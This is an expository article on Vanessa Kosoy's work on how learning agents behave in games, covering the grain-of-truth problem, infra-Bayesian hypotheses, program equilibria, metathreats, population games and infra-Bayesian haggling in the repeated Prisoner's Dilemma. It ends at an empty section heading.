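# Vanessa Kosoy on what learning agents converge to in games, and when they cooperate

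## What game theory leaves open when players have to learn

Vanessa Kosoy is an AI alignment researcher and former software engineer who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, which she calls the learning-theoretic agenda. Since 2015, her work has included studying how such agents behave when they play games with each other.

Kosoy asks what agents end up doing when they do not know each other's strategies and have to learn them from play, and whether general principles of learning, not tailored to any one game, lead them to cooperate. Classical game theory describes equilibria, the states in which rational players could come to rest, but explains much less about how players reach an equilibrium, or which one they reach when there are many. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her overview of the programme, Kosoy explains that this matters for alignment because AI systems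 will deal with humans and with other AI systems, and a theory of agents should guarantee something about how those dealings turn out. The guarantee might be that agents converge to a known kind of equilibrium, or that each gets at least some minimum payoff.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeated

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

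| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium in a single round, where a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. It is not Pareto-efficient, because an outcome is Pareto-efficient only when nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, and here both players would do better by cooperating and getting 2 each. The maximin payoff, which is the most a player can guarantee whatever the others do, is 1 in this game, since a defector always gets at least 1 and a cooperator may get 0. At equilibrium, each player therefore gets exactly what they could guarantee against an opponent trying to hurt them.

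Some theorists look for cooperation even in a single round, through the players' reasoning alone, an approach Douglas Hofstadter named superrationality. The more familiar route is to repeat the game. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the opponent's previous move. Whether this sustains cooperation depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts relative to this one. Multiplying all totals by 1 − γ puts them on the same scale as the payoff from one round, so a steady 2 per round is worth 2.

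Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat. Its next move depends only on the player's last move, so the player has three plans to compare. Always cooperating is worth 2. Always defecting brings 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 3(1 − γ) + γ, or 3 − 2γ. Alternating between defection and cooperation, starting with defection, brings 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, which is worth 3/(1 + γ). Both deviations are worth more than 2 exactly when γ is below 1/2. When γ is at least 1/2, tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself, and two players can cooperate forever in equilibrium.

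Kosoy does not think this settles the repeated game, though many people do, and the reasons are standard game theory but easy to forget. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, at every γ, because cooperating against an opponent who always defects brings 0 instead of 1 and changes nothing later. There are many other equilibria too. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain in equilibrium any average payoffs that the game can produce and that give each of them more than the maximin payoff. For instance, the players might repeat a three-round pattern in which both cooperate for two rounds, then player one defects while player two cooperates. Player one averages 7/3 and player two 4/3. Player two has reason to accept this if player one threatens to defect forever after any departure from the pattern, as in the strategy known as Grim. The definition of a Nash equilibrium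 does not favour 2 each over this arrangement, or over payoffs barely above 1.

Kosoy also considers a game that both players know will last exactly N rounds, all counting equally. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so in equilibrium they always defect. Kosoy notes that tit-for-tat is still an approximate equilibrium. A player facing it can gain at most one point, by defecting in the final round, and that gain averages 1/N per round, which approaches zero as the game gets longer. Still, cooperation is a weak solution if it depends on whether later rounds gradually count for less or the game stops at a known time.

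### Learning to predict an opponent

So far we have taken the players' strategies as given. Now suppose that Alice must learn Bob's by Bayesian inference. She starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each of her hypotheses about Bob, and after every round she shifts probability towards the hypotheses that best predicted his move. She can learn to predict him this way only if her prior gave his actual behaviour some probability. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a forum post by a scholar whom Kosoy supervised, explains that it generally will not, because if Bob is as complex as Alice, she cannot represent everything he might be. Kosoy gives the example of Alice simulating Bob, who is simulating Alice, so that she never finishes. In a March 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy allowed that a more powerful agent can have a weaker one among its hypotheses, but usually two agents cannot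 each have the other, which is known as the grain-of-truth problem.

The name comes from a positive result in Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993). They considered players of an infinitely repeated game who know their own payoffs, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximise expected utility. In the two-player version, they required each player's beliefs to contain "a grain of truth", meaning that each player assigns positive probability to the strategy the opponent actually chose. They proved that the players will then eventually predict the future of the game accurately and play a Nash equilibrium.

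Sets of strategies that meet the requirement exist, but for a long time the known ones were very small. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, retell an example for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. One of them, Grim, has no fixed round. For any prior over this set, the best response is also in the set. Two players who respond this way either cooperate forever or, after some finite time, defect forever. Adding tit-for-tat to the set breaks this property, because the best response to the enlarged set lies outside it.

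Two impossibility results suggest that the trouble is general. Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) studied games like Matching Pennies, where each player must keep the other guessing, and let the players be unsure of each other's payoffs. They proved that rational players will fail to predict each other and fail to reach a Nash equilibrium for all payoffs except a set of measure zero. John Nachbar (1997, 2005) showed, roughly, that if the set of strategies is rich enough, the players cannot all learn to predict their opponents and also play best responses to their own beliefs. Preparing for more kinds of opponent makes a learner's own best response more complicated, and therefore harder for the others to have anticipated.

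Leike and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the players an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether some program will output 1 with probability greater than p, and that program may itself consult the oracle. This could produce a paradox, for example when a program queries which of 0 and 1 it is more likely to output and then outputs the other. The oracle avoids the paradox by randomising in borderline cases. Here it gives each answer half the time, so the program outputs each digit half the time and neither answer is wrong. Using such an oracle, the researchers built a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to a wide range of priors over the class. Players who use Thompson sampling (drawing one hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acting on it) converge to an approximate Nash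 equilibrium, even if they do not know which game they are in.

The 2016 paper did not quite solve the problem as Kalai and Lehrer had posed it. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues supplied the missing proof, for ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They also showed that a computer can approximate the whole construction to any desired accuracy, though it can't compute how close it is at any given point.

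Kosoy and her collaborators accept the mathematics but dislike the assumption that all the players use the same reflective oracle. There are a great many such oracles, each corresponding to a different consistent way (a fixed point) of settling what everyone believes about everyone else. In the 2021 interview Kosoy called the approach "very fragile" for this reason, and in 2023 she wrote that it amounts to central coordination of the agents' design. Wyeth and colleagues themselves describe the oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point, so the disagreement is over whether a theory may assume one. That may be reasonable for idealised players, but a theory that assumes it for AI systems built by different developers without consulting each other takes for granted much of what one would like to explain.

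Even with the oracle, the agents might not cooperate. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike points out that the convergence theorem does not imply that two Thompson samplers will cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because always defecting is also an equilibrium. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their priors and on chance.

The same two gaps remain in a March 2026 result about present-day AI agents. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, considers agents that learn about their opponents by Bayesian updating and eventually play almost-best responses to what they believe. Kang proves that, with probability one, their play from some point on is close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The proof avoids Nachbar's obstacle by using Thomas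 Norman's (2022) idea that the agents need to predict and respond well only along the course the game actually takes, not after every history that might have occurred. The result requires a condition on the payoffs that excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors, but the Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies it.

The conditions on beliefs are what matter here. The general theorem assumes a grain of truth, in the sense that no agent may give probability zero to anything that can really happen in the game. Kang argues that language models behave more like samplers than maximisers, guessing at the opponent's strategy and responding to the guess, and for agents of that sort the assumptions are stronger:

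- Each agent works from a finite menu of possible opponent strategies, and the opponent's true strategy is on it.
- Every strategy on the menu gives every action at least some minimum probability, after every history.
- Play eventually exposes each wrong strategy on the menu as different from the true one.

Kang thinks the menu is easy to implement as a library of strategy templates, and suggests small random trembles to meet the second condition. But an opponent who is also learning and responding has a complicated strategy, and putting that strategy on the menu assumes that the grain-of-truth problem is already solved. The theorem is best read as showing what follows once agents have adequate models of each other. It does not show how two equally complex agents could acquire such models, and the equilibria it allows include permanent defection.

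### Hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy instead drops the requirement that Alice have a complete model of Bob. She and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for the more general problem of nonrealizability, where the true environment is too complex to be among the learner's hypotheses. They started from imprecise probability, which was already used in decision theory and mathematical economics. While an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over what will happen, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, in its simplest form, is a convex set of distributions, meaning that the set also contains every mixture of its members.

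On AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0, with the odd-numbered bits left entirely open. This hypothesis corresponds to the set of all distributions in which the even bits are certain to be 0, including those that no computer program could generate. A Bayesian could try to imitate this by averaging over the set, but the average is a single distribution, so it makes definite forecasts about the odd bits, which may be badly wrong.

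The agent chooses its action by planning for the worst distribution in the set. If it is offered a prize for naming an even bit correctly, it names 0 and can count on the full prize. For an odd bit, neither guess guarantees anything, because the set includes worlds where the bit is 0 and worlds where it is 1, but tossing a coin guarantees half the prize on average. Like a Bayesian, the agent starts with a prior over many hypotheses, each of them a set like this one, and learns which ones fit what it observes. If one of these sets contains the real world, the agent can learn this and exploit it.

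Alice might hypothesize that Bob cooperates whenever she cooperated in the previous round, without assuming anything about what he does otherwise. Tit-for-tat fits this hypothesis, and so do countless strategies too complicated for her to write down. If Alice is patient, the plan with the best worst-case payoff under this hypothesis is to keep cooperating, which earns her 2 a round.

Against less favourable opponents, she is guaranteed less. The hypothesis that the rules of the game hold and Bob may do anything is true whatever Bob is like. Planning for the worst case under this hypothesis means playing to secure the maximin payoff, which is the first thing infra-Bayesianism guarantees in a repeated two-player game. This guarantee is as good as one could ask for in a zero-sum game, because the opponent gains whatever she loses and so really is trying to bring about her worst outcome. According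 to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, two infra-Bayesian agents who can randomise will converge to a Nash equilibrium, provided each has a suitable description of the game among its hypotheses.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the guaranteed payoff is 1, which an agent can get by always defecting. Even this could be called a kind of convergence to Nash equilibrium, because by the folk theorem any payoffs above the maximin are equilibrium payoffs. Kosoy notes this herself and calls it disappointing. An agent can secure the maximin payoff by learning only the rules of the game and nothing about its opponent. For some time she found it hard to prove anything stronger. The idea that changed her outlook was haggling, in which agents start with hypotheses that predict a high payoff for themselves and lower their demands as play refutes those hypotheses.

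## One-shot games between programs and between strangers

Two players who meet only once cannot learn about each other from earlier rounds, but Kosoy has studied two settings in which they still know something about each other. In one, the players are computer programs that can read each other's code before they move. In the other, they are strangers who each know from many earlier games how strangers tend to behave.

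### Programs that read each other's code

Kosoy examined one-shot games between programs in *Superrationality in arbitrary games* (2015), an informal write-up of ideas she had discussed with a colleague. She started from causal decision theory, which tells an agent to consider only what its action causes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such an agent defects because its move has no effect on the opponent's. But if it can rewrite itself before the opponent inspects its code, the rewriting does affect the opponent's move, so the agent has a reason to make itself more cooperative. Kosoy modelled this as a new game in which a player's only move is to choose a program. Each program then receives the other's code, runs for a limited time, possibly tossing coins, and outputs a move in the original game.

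One program that does well is the "cliquebot", which compares the opponent's code with a stored copy of its own, cooperating if they match and defecting otherwise. Two cliquebots get 2 each. If one player submits a different program, the cliquebot defects and that player gets at most 1, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The idea is much older than Kosoy's post. In Filan's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a February 2026 episode of AXRP, the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld dates the setting to about 1984 and says that the early papers on it all found this program. He also explains that it is fragile, because the two programs defect against each other if one player types an extra space or writes the same rule in a different order.

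Kosoy was bothered that there are too many equilibria. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, just as two players who always defect are. Some cliquebots cooperate with probability p when they meet a copy of themselves and defect against everything else. Two such copies get an average of 1 + p each, which is 1.5 when p is one half. Neither player can gain by submitting a more cooperative program, because the other's program would defect against it. Almost any level of cooperation can therefore be stable, much as in the folk theorem for repeated games.

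### Thermodynamic equilibrium

To remove some of these equilibria, Kosoy supposed that players choose better actions more often but never with complete certainty. In a thermodynamic equilibrium at temperature T, a player takes action a with probability

P(a) = exp(U(a)/T) / Z

where U(a) is the expected payoff of a, given how the others play, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same as saying that each player maximises expected payoff plus T times the entropy of its own choices, entropy being a measure of how random they are.

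In the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always pays one point more than cooperating, so the formula gives cooperation a probability of 1/(1 + e^(1/T)). This is 0.27 at T = 1, 0.12 at T = 1/2 and 0.02 at T = 1/4, and it approaches 0 as T does. Kosoy is interested in this limit, which she calls equilibrium at zero temperature. Every finite game has at least one such equilibrium.

Lowering the temperature toward zero leads back to mutual defection in the plain game, but it may not in the game between programs. A program can defect against an always-defecting program but cooperate with more promising ones. It then does exactly as well as the always-defecting program when the opponent always defects, and better against some other opponents. Those other opponents turn up occasionally at any positive temperature, so the conditional cooperator has an advantage. Kosoy therefore believed that a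 pair of always-defecting programs is not an equilibrium at zero temperature.

Game theory already had a similar test, trembling-hand equilibrium, in which an equilibrium must survive rare mistakes by the players. Kosoy thought it too lenient, because the theorist can choose mistakes that let a bad equilibrium pass. In her version, the payoffs determine how likely each mistake is, so at low temperatures a mistake that loses two points is far rarer than one that loses one point.

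The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked in the comments whether this differed meaningfully from proper equilibrium, an older refinement in which mistakes that lose more payoff are also much rarer than those that lose less. Kosoy replied that at zero temperature it plausibly does not, so her use of the refinement may be newer than the refinement itself. She later suggested that in games with infinitely many strategies, her notion might do something that would be hard to reproduce with proper equilibrium.

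However, it does not eliminate partial cooperation. Kosoy says cliquebots that cooperate with probability p survive at zero temperature for every p above 0, so she needed something else.

### Metathreats

Kosoy described a partly cooperative cliquebot as an infinite tower of threats. The first threat is to defect against anyone who does not cooperate with probability exactly p. The second is to defect against anyone who does not make the first, the third is to defect against anyone who does not make the second, and so on. If the tower had a top, nobody would have a reason to make the highest threat, so nobody would have a reason to make the one below it, and so on down to the first. Kosoy's metathreat hierarchy is a way to give the tower a top.

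Level 0 of the hierarchy is the Prisoner's Dilemma. At level 1, each player chooses a rule for replying to the opponent's move, and at level 2, each chooses a rule for replying to the opponent's rule. The rules may use m coin tosses, so the smallest nonzero probability available is 2^(−m), or 1 in 1,024 when m is 10.

The outcome of two level-1 rules comes from an imagined process in which the players keep revising their moves, each applying its rule to the other's latest move. Payoffs depend on where this process settles in the long run. If both rules were exactly tit-for-tat, the process might never settle, because a player who cooperated and one who defected would swap moves forever. Kosoy therefore requires every rule to have at least one move that remains possible whatever the opponent does.

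Of the permitted rules that lean toward cooperation, the closest to tit-for-tat always answers C with C, and answers D with C only with probability 2^(−m). Suppose both players use it and start by defecting. They keep defecting until one of them answers D with C. After that they alternate, one cooperating while the other defects, until a second such reply brings both to cooperation. Mutual cooperation is the only state they never leave, because each always answers C with C.

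Neither player can gain by switching from the rule just described. In this game a player's payoff is 1, plus twice the opponent's probability of cooperating, minus their own. Against this rule, the opponent ends up cooperating almost exactly as often as the player does, so a player who cooperates with probability x gets about 1 + x. The best choice is therefore x = 1, and a player who always defects gets barely more than 1.

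Other Nash equilibria remain at level 1, including mutual defection. In another, both players answer C with C three times in four, and D with C one time in four. Each then gets 1.5, and neither can change their own payoff by switching rules. So the zero-temperature test is still needed. Kosoy wrote that for large m she believed only the nearly tit-for-tat rules would pass it, which would make mutual cooperation the unique level-1 metathreat equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but she gave no proof.

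The result also depends on the size of the payoffs. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, asked about asymmetric versions of the game in which each player still ranks the outcomes in the same order. Kosoy answered that mutual cooperation fails if it pays less than the average of exploiting and being exploited. In the game used here, that average is 1.5, and mutual cooperation pays 2. If defecting against a cooperator paid 5 instead of 3, the average would be 2.5, and a player facing the nearly tit-for-tat rule would do best by cooperating only three quarters of the time, for a payoff of about 2.13.

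For other games, Kosoy did not know whether the equilibria stop changing once the hierarchy is high enough, or whether they are then always Pareto-efficient. She also gave a second reading of the first level. The agent estimates how well things would go if it turned out to use each rule, picks a rule, then predicts the opponent's move and replies accordingly. She conceded that this was "not entirely natural", since the theory requires specifying which part of the world is the opponent.

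Research on games between programs has since moved from comparing code to predicting behaviour, for instance by simulating the opponent or proving something about what it will do. Oesterheld told Filan that people want cooperation to survive harmless differences between programs, but that this robustness still had no agreed formal definition. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* raises the more basic objection that the field's strongest results describe agents designed for particular games. A general reasoner would have to reach cooperation by the same methods it uses for everything else.

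### Strangers drawn from large populations

The second setting, the population game, reintroduces learning. Each role in the game has its own large population. Each round, every agent plays once against opponents chosen at random from the other populations and remembers the result. One agent's behaviour has a negligible effect on what everyone else experiences.

This removes a complication that arises when the same two agents keep meeting. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A player who keeps meeting the same opponent might go straight every time until the opponent learns to give way. There is no point in teaching a stranger this, because the next opponent will be somebody else.

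A researcher whom Kosoy supervised wrote out the details for a version in which each agent survives a round with probability γ and otherwise dies and is replaced by a newcomer with no memories. Payoffs are not discounted, but the chance of death has the same effect as a discount factor. Whatever ages the population starts with, they soon settle into a fixed pattern. Newcomers make up a share 1 − γ of the population, and a fraction γ of each age group survives to the next round, so the share of agents that have played t games is (1 − γ)γ^t. When γ is 0.99, the average agent has played 99 games.

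The researcher then proved that such a society has a steady state, in which the mix of memories in each population stays the same from one round to the next. The proof treats a round as a function that takes the current mix of memories and returns the next one. By Schauder's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from a compact convex set to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. Proving continuity takes some work, but compactness is harder because memories can be arbitrarily long. A sequence of possible societies might therefore approach one whose members have infinitely long memories, which is not a possible society. The proof rules this out by considering only societies that already have the age pattern above, so that very old agents are always rare and the theorem applies.

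In a steady state, an agent meets the same mix of opponents every round, so their moves are like repeated random draws from a fixed distribution. A very simple learner can handle this by counting how often opponents have made each move and playing the best response to those frequencies. Any Bayesian agent whose prior covers such draws would also learn to respond well. The grain-of-truth problem does not arise, because no agent has to model another agent's mind.

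Newcomers still make mistakes, but their mistakes matter less as agents live longer. At γ = 0.99, about 63% of agents have played fewer than 100 games, while at γ = 0.9999 only 1% have. As γ approaches 1, almost everyone plays close to a best response to everyone else, so the steady states approach Nash equilibria of the one-shot game. The researcher left open whether a society will reach a steady state from an arbitrary start, and whether every Nash equilibrium corresponds to a steady state.

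In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, so experienced strangers defect and get 1 each, although both would do better by cooperating. Living longer doesn't help them cooperate, because an agent's next opponent doesn't know how it treated the last one.

### Letting strangers see a little

In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a running thread of research notes, Kosoy proposed changing this by letting each agent see a fixed, limited part of its opponent's history. If an agent defects today, tomorrow's opponent may then know about it. Kosoy expected this to produce superrationality, for reasons drawn from her earlier idea of metathreats.

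She had noticed earlier that the same idea works in a repeated game. If two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma and each can respond only to the opponent's previous move, their strategies are almost the same as level-1 reply rules, except that the players actually play the rounds that are only hypothetical in the metathreat construction. Kosoy was "rather confident" that one could prove, after stating the claim more carefully, that mutual cooperation is the only thermodynamic equilibrium for very patient players.

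She then made what she called a bold conjecture about a much wider class of repeated games, in which players use strategies with finitely many internal states: if the players are very patient, all the thermodynamic equilibria are Pareto-efficient. The conjecture may also require that a strategy can always get back from any state to any other, which would exclude Grim, since it never cooperates again after a defection. If the conjecture were true, there would be good hope of a similar guarantee for learning agents.

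Kosoy expects the trouble with cliquebots and the folk theorem to return if agents can see the whole history and have unlimited memory. As an alternative to hiding part of the history, she suggested showing all of it to agents with little memory.

An agent with too little memory, though, cannot learn. If the amount is fixed, the agent cannot store probabilities precisely enough to bring its losses from ignorance down to zero. Kosoy thought it plausible that memory proportional to log(1/(1 − γ)) would usually be enough, since an agent could then count pieces of evidence over its effective lifetime. Counting to 100 takes 7 bits and counting to a million takes 20, so the requirement grows very slowly. Whether a memory of that size is also small enough to bring about cooperation is an open question.

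Kosoy remarked that seeing an agent's entire history is arguably equivalent to seeing its source code. A commenter objected that a history does not show what the agent will do later, or what it would do against someone else, and that even source code may leave some facts about the agent's behaviour unprovable. Kosoy replied that if the agent's policy is fixed, its history is all one needs to simulate it in a given round. That is right when the observer already knows the policy, as it might after long experience of a population whose members all follow the same one, but the commenter's objection still holds for an opponent whose policy is unfamiliar.

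### Why Kosoy studies repeated games first

Most people interested in superrationality want cooperation in a single encounter, and Kosoy has had to explain why she spends so much time on repeated games. Her main reason is that in theories of one-shot decisions, the agent usually starts with a complete model of its situation. She wants to know how the agent could have learned that model. Learning requires evidence, and repetition is the simplest way to gather it.

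Her example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that contains a small sum. A predictor has put a large prize in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since the contents are already settled. But if the agent faces the problem every day, it finds the prize only on days when it takes just the closed box. Kosoy observes that virtually any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, meaning one that learns by trial and error from rewards, will end up taking one box, so the dispute between decision theories hardly matters here.

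Ordinary reinforcement learning fails in counterfactual mugging even when the problem is repeated. In this problem, a predictor asks the agent for money if a coin lands one way. If it lands the other way, the predictor pays the agent, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the money when asked. Kosoy says that infra-Bayesian agents get the right answer in repeated versions of such problems that meet a fairness condition called pseudocausality. This condition rules out some versions of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into the box before choosing, but it is weaker than the condition causal decision theory would need.

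Her other reason comes from the alignment researcher Abram Demski, who argues that in "logical time" all games are repeated games. Before a single encounter, an agent can imagine many others and learn from how they turn out. Kosoy formalizes this idea as metacognitive agents, which learn partly through thought experiments and partly in the world, where some mistakes are irreversible. The computing power available for the thought experiments plays the role of time. She says her conclusions about haggling in repeated games would carry over to one-shot games in this framework.

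That still leaves out the case of an agent that meets many others, each only once, and can read their source code but does not know in advance what code means. It would have to learn this by comparing the programs it has read with what their owners went on to do. Kosoy calls this a major challenge. She believes a solution exists but says she has only vague ideas about what it would be.

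## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two infra-Bayesian learners

Kosoy has a more definite proposal, infra-Bayesian haggling, for two learners who meet repeatedly. The fullest account is *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which a scholar posting as hannagabor expanded from Kosoy's draft while at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The post list in LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* dates it to 20 May 2024.

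The players know their own payoffs and see each other's moves, but they need not know each other's payoffs. Each has a finite set of hypotheses about how the other behaves and a prior over that set. The two players can have different sets and different priors. Each then follows the same procedure:

1. Keep only the hypotheses that fit everything that has happened so far.
2. Among those, find the ones under which the agent could guarantee itself the highest payoff.
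3. Draw one of these at random, in proportion to their prior probabilities.
4. Work out the best plan on the assumption that this hypothesis is true.
5. Follow the plan until the opponent does something that the hypothesis rules out, then go back to step 1.

This agent acts on the most favourable surviving hypothesis, however improbable, until play refutes it, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would weigh all the surviving hypotheses by their probability. The agent plans for the worst opponent that fits a given hypothesis, but it is optimistic when choosing between hypotheses. This kind of optimism is common in reinforcement learning, where it is called Upper Confidence Bound.

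### Hypotheses as small machines

Each hypothesis is a machine with a finite number of states. For every state and every move the agent might make, it specifies which moves are possible for the opponent in that round and which state comes next. The hypothesis that the opponent plays tit-for-tat needs only two states:

| State | Opponent's possible moves | Next state if the agent cooperates | Next state if the agent defects |
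|---|---|---|---|
| **Friendly (start)** | Cooperate | Friendly | Hostile |
| **Hostile** | Defect | Friendly | Hostile |

This machine fully determines the opponent's behavior. If its hostile state allowed either move, it would express the looser hypothesis that the opponent cooperates whenever the agent has just cooperated. The worth of a hypothesis is the payoff that the agent's best plan guarantees against every opponent who fits it. Both hypotheses are worth 2 to a patient agent.

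Every agent's set also includes the hypothesis that the opponent may do anything, which needs only one state. Nothing can refute it, so the agent never runs out of hypotheses. An agent acting on this hypothesis in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects every time, which guarantees it the maximin payoff of 1.

The agent must be able to test one hypothesis without ruining its chances under the others. It can't do this against an opponent playing Grim, because testing any hypothesis that calls for a defection limits it to a payoff of 1 per round from then on. The write-up therefore requires hypotheses to be resettable, meaning that the agent can return to the starting state from any state. Tit-for-tat is resettable because one cooperative move restores the starting state, but Grim is not. The scholar notes that weaker conditions would also be enough.

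The most unusual hypotheses involve passwords. In the simplest kind, the agent believes that if it makes a particular sequence of moves, such as defect, defect, cooperate, the opponent will then cooperate for as long as the agent does. While the agent is entering the password, the opponent may do anything. More generally, the password can start a repeating pattern, such as three rounds of mutual cooperation followed by one in which the opponent exploits the agent. There are 2^n passwords of length n, and the rounds spent entering one barely affect a very patient agent's overall payoff. Each agent can therefore have many hypotheses that are all worth about the same.

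### What the algorithm guarantees

The write-up proves two propositions about a single agent using this procedure. Proposition 1 supposes that the opponent's actual behaviour fits some hypothesis h in the agent's set, and that h has positive prior probability. Then, as γ approaches 1, the agent gets at least what h is worth. The proof gives a bound for any γ:

payoff ≥ V(h, γ) − 3(1 − γ)|H|N²R

Here V(h, γ) is the worth of h, |H| is the number of hypotheses, N is the number of states in the largest hypothesis, and R is the largest difference between two payoffs.

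Since h is true, it always survives step 1, so the agent never acts on a hypothesis worth less than h. But it might still lose by acting on a false hypothesis. Suppose it is acting on a false hypothesis g, and play takes g's machine round a loop, back to an earlier state. Play has not yet refuted g, so an opponent who repeated that loop forever would also fit g. The agent's average payoff around the loop therefore can't be much lower than what g is worth, because otherwise g would be worth less. This holds even if the agent entered the loop far from the starting state, because resettability lets it get back to the start within N rounds, so g is worth nearly the same from either place.

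The remaining rounds are those outside any loop and those in which a hypothesis fails. Each hypothesis accounts for at most about N of these, and a fixed number of bad rounds has little effect on a patient player's overall payoff.

The required patience can still be considerable. With 10 hypotheses of at most 5 states each, and R equal to 3 as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the possible loss is 2,250(1 − γ). Keeping it below 0.1 requires 1 − γ to be less than 1/22,500, which means looking ahead about 22,500 rounds. If the agent instead has a hypothesis for every password of up to 10 moves, it has 2,046 hypotheses of up to 11 states each, and the same calculation gives about 22 million rounds. These are worst-case figures, and actual learning may be much faster.

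Proposition 2 extends the result to the infinite collection of all hypotheses of this kind. They can be listed, and a more patient agent can use more of the list, including the first k hypotheses only when γ is high enough to keep the loss on each of them below 1/k. Every hypothesis is then included at some level of patience. However, this describes a family of agents, one for each γ. Kosoy would also like a single agent that keeps adding hypotheses as it plays. It would occasionally abandon a settled pattern to try for a higher payoff. This might refute the other player's hypotheses, and Kosoy hopes that both players would then settle down again using longer passwords.

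Neither proposition shows that two agents will cooperate. If Bob always defects, the best true hypothesis about him is worth only 1, so two agents who defect against each other forever both satisfy Proposition 1. The argument for cooperation depends on what happens while both agents are lowering their demands.

### Two haggling players

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent begins with the very simple hypothesis that the other always cooperates, which would let it earn 3 per round by defecting. Both therefore defect in the first round, which refutes both hypotheses. The agents then try hypotheses with slightly lower payoffs, for example that the other will cooperate in nine rounds out of ten while the agent keeps defecting, which would earn it an average of 2.8 per round. These fail too, because each agent is defecting while expecting the other to keep cooperating in most rounds.

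An agent's demand is the worth of the hypothesis it is currently acting on. Demands never rise, because refutations only remove hypotheses. Both players can keep their hypotheses only if some repeating pattern of moves gives each what they demand. If one player demands x, where x is between 2 and 3, the other can get at most 6 − 2x. For example, if one player demands 2.8, the other can get at most 0.4, which is less than they can guarantee by defecting.

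If the two players are similar, their demands fall at about the same rate until both reach 2. Suppose Alice now believes Bob will cooperate once she has defected three times, and Bob believes Alice will cooperate once he has defected five times. In the fourth round from then, Alice cooperates and Bob defects, so her hypothesis fails. Suppose that under the next hypothesis she draws, she defects once more before cooperating. She and Bob then both start cooperating in the sixth round. From then on, each sees what they expected, and they cooperate forever, getting 2 each.

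Neither password affected the other player. The passwords help only because they give each agent many attempts at a payoff of 2, with different delays, so the two are likely to eventually start cooperating in the same round.

Suppose player one has fewer ambitious hypotheses than player two. Player one uses them up sooner, and might demand only 1.5 while player two still demands 2.25. Three rounds of mutual cooperation followed by one round in which player two exploits player one would give them these average payoffs. The expected outcome is a mixture like this, which is still Pareto-efficient but favours the player who conceded more slowly.

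If player one has far fewer ambitious hypotheses than player two, its demand may fall to 1 while player two is still asking for too much. At that level, the hypothesis that allows everything becomes a candidate, and it has a high prior probability because it is so simple. Once player one adopts it, it defects forever, and player two's remaining ambitious hypotheses fail one after another until both players get 1. Player one could instead draw a hypothesis, also worth 1, in which mutual cooperation alternates with being exploited. Player one would then get 1 and player two 2.5. According to the write-up, the outcome where both get 1 is more probable.

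The prior therefore works somewhat like bargaining power. A player with more ambitious hypotheses can expect a better deal, unless it holds out so long that the other player gives up on cooperation.

### The two conjectures

The write-up's first conjecture concerns games with a single Pareto-efficient outcome, for any number of players. An example is the stag hunt, where everyone prefers a stag to a rabbit, but they can catch a stag only if everyone hunts it. The conjecture is that the players settle on the best outcome with probability approaching 1 as they allow larger and larger hypotheses, provided that password hypotheses always keep at least some fixed share of the prior and the passwords vary enough in length.

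In the supporting argument, the rounds in which a player finishes a password are the steps of a random walk. The players succeed if their walks land on the same round. As the permitted length grows, the number of passwords to try becomes much larger than the number of ways the players can be out of step, so their walks should land on the same round before they run out of passwords. This would be an advance on equilibrium analysis, because everyone hunting rabbits is also a Nash equilibrium of the stag hunt.

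The second conjecture is that, in two-player games in general, either the players settle close to a Pareto-efficient outcome, or one of them gets only its maximin payoff and the other plays a best response to that player's strategy.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second ending is mutual defection, but in other games it can be less harmful. Suppose two friends want to meet at a pub and prefer different ones, though each would rather have company than sit alone in their favourite. If one always goes to their favourite, the other does best to follow, and they at least spend the evening together. If neither insists, the write-up predicts that they will divide their time between the pubs. It also predicts that a prior favouring simple hypotheses will steer players toward simple patterns, much as most people choose ABC when asked to put A, B and C in the same order as each other without conferring.

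### What is missing from the argument

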